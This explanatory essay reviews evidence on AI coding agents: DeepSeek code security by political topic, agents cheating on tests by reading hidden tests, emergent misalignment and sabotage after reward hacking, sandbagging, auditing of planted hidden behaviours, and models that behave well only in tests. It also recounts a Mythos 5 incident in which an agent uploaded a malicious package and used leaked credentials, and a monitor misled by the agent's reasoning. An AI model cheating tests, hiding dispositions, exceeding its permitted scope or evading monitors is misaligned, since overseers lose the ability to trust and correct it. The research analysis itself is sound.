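Each version of the prompt produced 250 programs, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If none of the phrases had any effect and the true rate was 19% throughout, the chance that at least one of the other 120 versions would reach 68 would be about 11%. If the true rate was instead 21% and the baseline happened to come out a little low, the chance would be about 75%. Both chances would be higher if the five answers to each task resemble one another.

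CrowdStrike could answer this from its own data. The list of phrases adds up to 121 versions if each political phrase appeared with 12 different customers. An average for Tibet would then cover 3,000 programs, and a rise of eight points in that average would be very unlikely to arise by chance. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure. One would have suspected these topics beforehand, which makes a chance result less likely. It also says that a smaller model trained on R1's answers showed the same pattern, often more strongly. Without the rates, readers can't tell how large the general effect is.

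### Differences that disappear

*Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, shows that the country assigned to a model can easily seem to affect its code. The researchers collected 30.7 million Python programs from seven models. Each prompt assigned the model a gender, one of 112 countries or one of 234 occupations, then gave it an ordinary programming task. They measured how closely each program resembled a reference solution and whether it passed its tests.

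For each combination of a model and a set of tasks, they calculated how widely the averages for different countries were spread, σ_obs. Then they shuffled the results within each task 1,000 times, so that the country labels no longer meant anything, and calculated the typical spread again, σ_null. The part of the spread that chance can't explain is

√max(0, σ_obs² − σ_null²)

Before this correction, countries differed more than genders or occupations in 12 of the 14 combinations, mainly because there were fewer programs per country, which made the averages less precise. In the median case, the spread was exactly what shuffled labels would produce. Occupations had a real effect on the form of the code, but it came to 0.14 points on the similarity scale, and the occupations that scored highest with one model did not tend to score highest with another.

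*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) measured security, which Eren and colleagues did not, and found no systematic relation between the persona in the prompt and security flaws in code from two models. In code from one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, a scanner found 34 flaws for one persona and 71 for another, so reporting only those two personas would misleadingly suggest a relation. *SecDrift* (2026) varied the business sector instead. The share of vulnerable programs differed consistently between models, ranging from 11.6% to 16.1% among those that nearly always produced code, but did not differ consistently between sectors.

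These results do not refute CrowdStrike's finding, because they come from prompts that mention a bank or a Brazilian rather than Falun Gong. They do mean that researchers should compare a difference between a few chosen phrases with the differences that appear when the labels are shuffled before trying to explain it.

### Sabotage, association or disruption

Suppose the effect is real. People have proposed several causes, and they predict different patterns.

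| Explanation | When the code should get worse |
|---|---|
| Intent | For groups the Chinese government opposes, with flaws an attacker could use |
| Learned association | For any group that training has presented as bad |
| Poor examples | For places with little good code to learn from, politically sensitive or not |
| General disruption | After any troubling or distracting detail, with errors of every kind |

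CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. One of CrowdStrike's examples also counts against sabotage, because a saboteur would want the program to run. In that example, the model wrote a payment program for a financial institution in Tibet. The program contained secret values that anyone could read, but it also wasn't valid code in the requested language.

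CrowdStrike favors the explanation that the model learned an association. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for this may have linked words like "Uyghurs" with something negative, which then affects everything the model writes after seeing them. Results CrowdStrike released two months earlier suggest that such an association, if it exists, isn't limited to Chinese politics. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, about 23% of normal responses were flawed, compared with more than 42% for projects linked to Islamic State, a terrorist group that developers everywhere train models to be wary of.

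TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* also mentions the possibility that code from some regions is worse. That might apply to Tibet, but it is a poor explanation for Islamic State, since there is probably little code labelled as written for it.

The refusals are consistent with general disruption. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong. In some of these cases, its reasoning trace contained a remark that the group was sensitive, a decision to focus on the technical side and a detailed plan, but the answer was a one-line refusal. A model that comes close to refusing may produce a less complete program when it does answer. Refusals also change which programs are counted. If the model mostly refused simple requests, the remaining programs would be harder and contain more flaws, even if it wrote each one as well as it otherwise would.

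Association and disruption are hard to separate with the phrases CrowdStrike used, because the groups presented as bad in training are also the ones whose mention disrupts the model's output. Testing an upsetting detail that involves no such group, such as a fire that has just destroyed the customer's office, would help separate them. If the code gets worse for that customer too, disruption is the better explanation. Association is the better explanation if the code doesn't get worse for that customer but does for a fictional gang that the prompt describes as criminal.

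All these explanations describe dispositions, but only intent would make the flaws evidence of a purpose.

### Passing the tests

Evidence of purpose is easier to find when an agent does something that makes sense only as a way to get a good score. Programmers check code with tests, short programs that run it on sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers. An agent can pass these tests with useless code. If the tests for a tax calculator use prices of 10, 50 and 200, the agent can store the three answers in a table. It can also edit the tests or make the program exit early with a signal that means success.

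Storing a list of answers is cheating when it lets a program pass the tests without doing what the user asked for, but a calendar program may sensibly store the dates of public holidays. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes such cheating easy to detect by altering the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. A model can pass only by violating the description, so its pass rate is the share of tasks in which it did so. GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks in one version built from real software projects. Models cheated less when they couldn't see the tests, and the wording of the instructions also made a large difference.

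As in the shutdown experiment, the conflict allows a more charitable interpretation. Descriptions go out of date, and a programmer who sees that a test conflicts with the description may conclude that the test is right. A model that changes its program to pass the test, and mentions the conflict, has arguably made a reasonable choice. This defence doesn't apply to a model that special-cases the test's exact input or rewrites the comparison so that everything counts as equal.

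Models also cheat when nobody has planted a contradiction. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. OpenAI also acknowledges instances of cheating in its documentation for the model, according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

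The cheating made it nearly impossible to say how capable the model was. METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled human would need.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
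| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. When a model cheats, it shows a propensity to cheat but not whether it could have done the task properly. Counting the attempt as either a failure or a success assumes an answer to that question. Discarding it left METR without data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for the estimate.

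METR adds that the rate of cheating probably depends on the prompts and task wording as well as the model, so a fair comparison between models must use the same prompts and wording.

The finished code may not reveal that a model cheated. Stored answers are visible in a program, but an agent that has read the hidden solution can copy it and submit clean, correct code. Only the log of the agent's actions would show where the code came from.

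### From bad code to bad character

Two training experiments from 2025 seem to suggest that insecure or dishonest code is a sign that a model is malicious in general, which would make such code much more alarming.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selection of these questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious, for example calling for AI to enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

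In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had said that it was for a class on computer security. The model trained on these conversations did not become broadly malicious, so the code alone can't have caused the change. The experiments differed in whether writing the code amounted to harming an unsuspecting user or helping a teacher, which fits Marks and colleagues' account of post-training.

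*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a similar effect from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The researchers told a model about several ways to fool automatic tests, then trained it on real programming exercises in which these tricks earned full marks. As the model learned to use the tricks, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

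This study also included a control in which the researchers told the model during training that fooling the tests was acceptable, which changed the meaning of the act. The model went on cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

Both experiments show that training a model on bad code can make it bad in general. Someone reading a model's code has to infer in the other direction, from bad code to a bad model, and this inference is much weaker because models write bad code for many other reasons. Suppose one model in a hundred is broadly malicious and writes insecure code in 80% of security-related tasks, while ordinary models do so in 15%, close to the rates that *SecDrift* and CrowdStrike found. One insecure program then raises the probability that the model is malicious from 1% to only about 5%.

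More insecure programs from the same model would help less than one might expect. Twenty in a row would practically rule out an ordinary model that writes insecure code 15% of the time, but not an incompetent one. Incompetence is common even when security is the whole purpose of the request. When Rashidi asked models to repair insecure code, they succeeded 77% of the time, and a frequent failure was to remove the dangerous part without adding the proper defence.

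CrowdStrike's appeal to emergent misalignment needs the same caution. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code gave it a malicious character. CrowdStrike proposes that political training made DeepSeek-R1 adopt a negative character in certain contexts, which led it to write insecure code. That is possible, but CrowdStrike's experiment didn't test it, and the flaws in the model's code can't confirm it on their own. One could look for other signs, such as worse medical advice for Uyghur users.

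Cheating on tests is better evidence of a model's dispositions than a security flaw is, because an agent seldom fools a test by accident. But it is evidence of a willingness to cheat on tests, which the Anthropic study shows can occur with or without wider misconduct, depending on how training led the model to view the cheating. A user who finds a program that exits early to fake a pass usually knows nothing about that training, but still has good reason to check the model's other work, starting with tasks where a shortcut would hurt someone.

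The user's request matters as much as the program. If the user wrote "it's only a mock-up for tomorrow's demo, just make the checks go green", an early exit that makes the tests pass is what the user asked for. But if the agent faked the pass and then reported that everything worked, the report is more damaging evidence than the code. A model that can't write secure code may say in good faith that its code is secure, but an agent that has just rigged a test has a record of doing so in its context when it claims success.

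## What a clean record shows

An agent that rigs a test leaves evidence, but examiners often find nothing. For example, Souly and colleagues tested four frontier models in sabotage scenarios and confirmed no case of research sabotage. The models may have no disposition to sabotage research, or they may do it too rarely for the tests to catch, or only in situations the tests left out.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

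Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate p. It gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, ten million uses of the model would produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 trials can't show that. It would take about 30 million clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure in ten million uses.

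Trials are often less independent than they look. An evaluator might reach 3,000 trials by running 30 prompts 100 times each. If the model either always or never fails on a given prompt, she has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 9.5%. Scoring errors can also raise the bound, and a judge model that misses half of all failures doubles it.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A model that misbehaves in only one setting out of ten will pass any number of trials in the other nine. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reports that auditors who build scenarios from scratch can produce contrived stories, inconsistencies and clues that the scenario is a test. The paper instead starts from a public record of an ordinary coding session and has an auditing model continue it for several turns. This makes the beginning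 realistic, but the auditor still invents the rest.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A trial that ends in a refusal counts as a success, even if the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures in a much larger set of prompts. For each prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate this by sampling many replies or by calculating the model's probability of writing a specific harmful sentence.

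Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest p, so the method looks only at those. It converts each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. If one prompt in n scores above ψ, then for large n the relation is approximately a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, predicts such a line under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line to larger n.

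Suppose the top prompt in 100 has a p of 0.0045% and the top prompt in 1,000 has a p of 0.67%. −ln p has then halved, from 10 to 5, and a straight-line extrapolation halves it again with every tenfold increase in n. The forecast is 8% for the top prompt in 10,000 and 29% for the top prompt in 100,000. A trial of 1,000 prompts, with one reply each, would very probably have shown no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with prompts asking how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, though mostly on very small probabilities of one exact sentence. A simpler method, which fits a curve to the whole sample, was off by a factor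 of about 250 on average. It also forecast too low a value, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

The method did better when the researchers sampled replies and checked them for a key piece of information. It correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in various jobs and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no sampled prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

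Small probabilities also add up, so 100,000 prompts that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of success give an attacker a 63% chance overall.

Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts in the test and in use come from the same source, an assumption that attackers who adapt to the model would break. Their simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than their tests. The method needs some sampled prompts that come close to producing misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in only one of ten settings and the sample covers the other nine, every p is zero and there is no line to extend.

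### What a clean result does to a suspicion

Often the evaluator wants to know whether the model has a bad disposition at all, such as a readiness to sabotage research. Let π be the probability of this before the examination. Let d be the detection rate, the share of bad models that the examination catches, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of good models that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is bad despite a clean result is

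π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose the prior probability that a model is bad, π, is 5%, and the examination wrongly flags 10% of good models (f). If it detects 60% of bad models (d), a clean result lowers the probability that the model is bad to about 2.3%. If it detects 95%, the probability falls to about 0.3%. Reports of the two examinations might look the same, so readers can't tell how much a clean result should reassure them unless d has been measured.

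The false-alarm rate has little effect on this result, since with no false alarms the 2.3% would be 2.1%. It matters a great deal when the examination flags a model, because with d at 60% and f at 10% an alarm raises the probability only to 24%.

Repeating the examination helps only if the second attempt can catch bad models that the first missed. If the two attempts are independent, a second clean result lowers the 2.3% to about 1.0%. But if bad models pass because the examination doesn't include the kind of situation that would expose them, they will pass again, and the second result adds nothing.

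Evidence from earlier models can help set the starting probability. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, relies partly on such evidence. Earlier Claude models showed no warning signs of hidden, consistent harmful goals in widespread use, which suggests that the company's training doesn't tend to produce such goals. But Mythos Preview was a bigger step up in capability than previous releases, so Anthropic gives this argument less weight than it used to.

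### Planting something to find

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown, so nobody can count the naturally misaligned models that an examination has missed. Researchers therefore measure d on planted dispositions. In an auditing game, one group trains a disposition into a model, and another group investigates the model without knowing what the disposition is.

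In 2025 Anthropic had four teams investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective related to reward hacking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. That result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the exercise provides little evidence about other dispositions.

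An auditing game can measure false alarms only if some of the models are innocent. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) therefore allowed one side to include innocent models to mislead the auditors. It also required proof that the guilty models were underperforming rather than incapable, so each had to do at least ten percentage points better on some task when given a password. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors who could observe only the models' inputs and outputs could not identify the sandbagging ones.

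### AuditBench

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't investigate a model again once they know what is wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent audit 56 models instead. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many conversations, while others appear only in particular ones, as with a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

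The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one version on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the resulting models readily confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a milder or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two methods of training against confession.

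The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always set system prompts and hold conversations with the model. In most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if a judge model marked any of them correct. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues many plain texts | 58.0% |
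| The model writes the user's messages in many conversations | 53.2% |
| The model continues many prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful tools, a helper model wrote many varied inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques had success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than plain conversation. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue plain text, the agent never tried it.

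One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found this through conversation alone. But when the tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

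Tools that read or change activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

Useful evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. Petri's summaries described quite directly how one model grew more enthusiastic over a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy. The summaries also made the agent explore less. After reading them, it questioned the model about a third as often, and many of its questions were about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Thinking of the right hypothesis is harder than finding a clue, because the auditor doesn't know which of many possible behaviours to look for.

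Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The best tool found 86.6% of behaviours in models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. In models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the tools found 22.2% on average. With the 10% false-alarm rate used above, a clean audit would lower the probability of a bad disposition from the 5% prior to 0.8% if the detection rate were 86.6%, but only to 4.4% if it were 22.2%.

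Neither figure is quite the detection rate that Bayes' rule requires. The agent could start from the fact that every model had something hidden, and it had ten guesses. An auditor who must also decide whether there is anything to find has a harder task. But a company can use a stronger auditor and far more than 25,000 tokens.

### Do planted dispositions resemble natural ones?

A planted disposition may be easier to find than a natural one because it comes from a small, concentrated set of training examples. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, while a natural disposition might be more diffuse. For example, the invented users from Anthropic probably came straight from the planted model's training conversations, but a natural tendency to flatter powerful people might have no such telltale source.

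How researchers build a planted model also affects the result. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for planted gender and race biases. When it had only a model's inputs and outputs, its success correlated at 0.79 with how readily the model put its bias into words. A high detection rate may therefore reflect how readily models state their biases more than how skilful the auditing is.

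Planted dispositions can also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, and few natural dispositions would come with such training. Detection rates for planted dispositions may therefore be higher or lower than the rate for the disposition the evaluator is worried about.

The four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study of reward hacking are closer to the natural case, because Anthropic made them with realistic variants of its own training process. Anthropic's automated audit rated all four as less aligned than corresponding ordinary models. Judging a new model is harder, because it has no ordinary counterpart to compare it with. In another exercise, the automated audit identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours that system prompts had given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

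In its most recent exercise of this kind before April 2026, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code only under particular working conditions, and the audit missed the behaviour. Anthropic says this fits its view that an audit may overlook behaviour that occurs rarely or never in the situations it covers. The company's monitoring of real use did catch the flaws, and the tools that check its training data flagged the examples used to train the behaviour.

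In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi takes the audit's miss as confirmation that a misaligned model could pass every evaluation using a fairly simple strategy, if it arrived at one unnoticed during training. He is still confident that Anthropic is right about Mythos Preview. These views are compatible because the exercise shows that the audit can miss a bad model, but not that training is likely to produce one it would miss.

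Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found its behaviour roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The instructions for a cybersecurity exercise stated that Mythos 5 had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Anthropic concedes that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

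Before the incident, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. That scenario was modelled on the incident, so the result can't be used to estimate the rate in other situations. An audit of a few dozen runs that included this scenario would have found the problem, but a million runs of the existing tests might have missed it.

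The search for further incidents shows how hard it is to interpret a clean result, even when the evidence has already been recorded. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set that contained another incident. It then searched roughly 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four 6% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew what these four looked like, which may have made them easier to find.

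### A model that behaves well only in tests

The cases so far leave open whether a better set of tests could settle the matter. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that finite tests of behaviour can't distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only when tested. Let h be the interaction so far, and z any cues that tell the model something about whether it is in a test. A model θ then takes action a with probability

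π_θ(a | h, z)

The argument has three premises:

1. Evaluators observe the model in only a finite set of situations.
2. A model can make its behaviour depend on z.
3. Two different models can behave identically in all the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

The probability of any test record depends on what the evaluator sends, which cues are present and how the model responds. In the tests, these are all the same for the two models in premise 3. Each possible record is therefore as likely from one model as from the other, and no way of scoring the records can distinguish the two models.

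The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on premise 3, which already assumes that the tests look the same for both models. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the existence of such pairs follows directly from finite testing, and presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility. Premise 2 isn't needed for the conclusion, because a model that goes wrong only when someone mentions a town no tester thought of would also pass, without recognising a test. Broader testing might eventually include the town, but it won't expose a model that recognises every new test as a test.

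The theorem also doesn't establish how probable the second model is. Suppose that before testing there is a 95% chance that a model is good, a 4% chance that it misbehaves in tests and in use, and a 1% chance that it misbehaves only in use. A clean result on a perfect set of tests with no false alarms eliminates the 4%, so the probability that the model is bad falls from 5% to 1/96, or about 1.04%. The tests are very informative, but more tests of the same kind can't lower the probability further.

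Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents crossing a grid that contains lava. Blue guardrails always surround a bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%. An evaluator who knew that guardrails mattered could have found the problem at once by removing them from some of the tests. With a language model, she may not know which cues affect its behavior as the guardrails did here.

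### How recognisable can a test be?

Making tests harder to recognise limits how far behaviour in them can differ from behaviour in use. Santos-Grueiro derives the bound

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

V is the largest possible difference between an action's probability in tests and its probability in use. I(Z; R) measures how much the cues Z reveal about whether the model is in a test or in use (R). If they reveal nothing, V is zero.

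The bound has a simpler counterpart. Suppose an ideal observer sees the same cues as the model, half the time from tests and half the time from use, and identifies which it is with accuracy s. Then

V ≤ 2s − 1

If the best possible observer can tell tests from real use with 60% accuracy, the model could misbehave in 0% of tests and 20% of real use. To guarantee a difference of no more than 0.1 percentage points, that accuracy would have to be at most 50.05%. Realistic tests can therefore rule out a large gap, but they can hardly rule out the rare failures that matter most in a model with millions of users. Showing that one particular model fails to recognise the tests when asked isn't enough, because a better observer might still recognise them.

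These limits describe what a model could do with the cues, but an actual model may use the cues badly. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to print one harmless label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. The model was right every time with the wording used in training, but only 15.9% of the time with 2,880 reworded prompts. Santos-Grueiro infers that it followed a different policy in the other cases, about 84% of them.

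The detailed results don't support this. In the 1,440 reworded prompts that announced an evaluation, the model never printed the deployment label. It printed the right label 458 times and neither label 982 times, so it had mostly failed to follow the required format, not switched to its other behaviour. A tester who used only the original wording would have seen a perfect record, but varying the wording would have revealed something odd straight away. More capable models may respond to a cue's meaning instead of its wording, which would make them harder to catch by rewording prompts.

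### Evidence beyond behaviour

If two models run in the same software and behave identically in every test but differently in use, their weights must differ. Evidence about their internals can therefore, in principle, distinguish them when the tests can't. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools, which analyse activations, showed that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing so in its reasoning. To find out whether this suspicion changed its behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the activations related to recognising evaluations and ran its tests again. The model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse and to obey harmful system prompts, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

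That is some evidence against the possibility that the model behaves well only because it recognises tests. But Anthropic has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably expose such a model. Like any other examination, methods that read activations need to be tested on models with planted dispositions, and in AuditBench they worked less well than giving the model a wide variety of inputs.

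Anthropic also argues that Mythos Preview probably couldn't hide harmful goals throughout an assessment even if it had them, because in separate tests it had limited success at keeping secrets and carrying out hidden side tasks. If Anthropic is right, the second model in Santos-Grueiro's argument is less probable even before any test of conduct. But a model with something to hide might fail the secrecy and side-task tests on purpose. Anthropic calls it surprising that Mythos Preview did worse on some of them than Opus 4.6, its less capable predecessor. The company thinks deliberate failure is unlikely but can't rule it out.

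Training records are another source of evidence, and they don't depend on whether the finished model recognises a test. In Anthropic's exercise, they revealed the disposition that the audit had missed. This works when the cause is visible in the training examples, as it was in that exercise because researchers had put it there. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic searched the model's training for the source of its tendency to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet, but found no single cause.

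Monitoring real use avoids the difference between tests and use, but it can only find misconduct that has already begun, and it can miss some of it. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident to one of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the event, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions. The agent's reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as happening in a simulation. When the researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.
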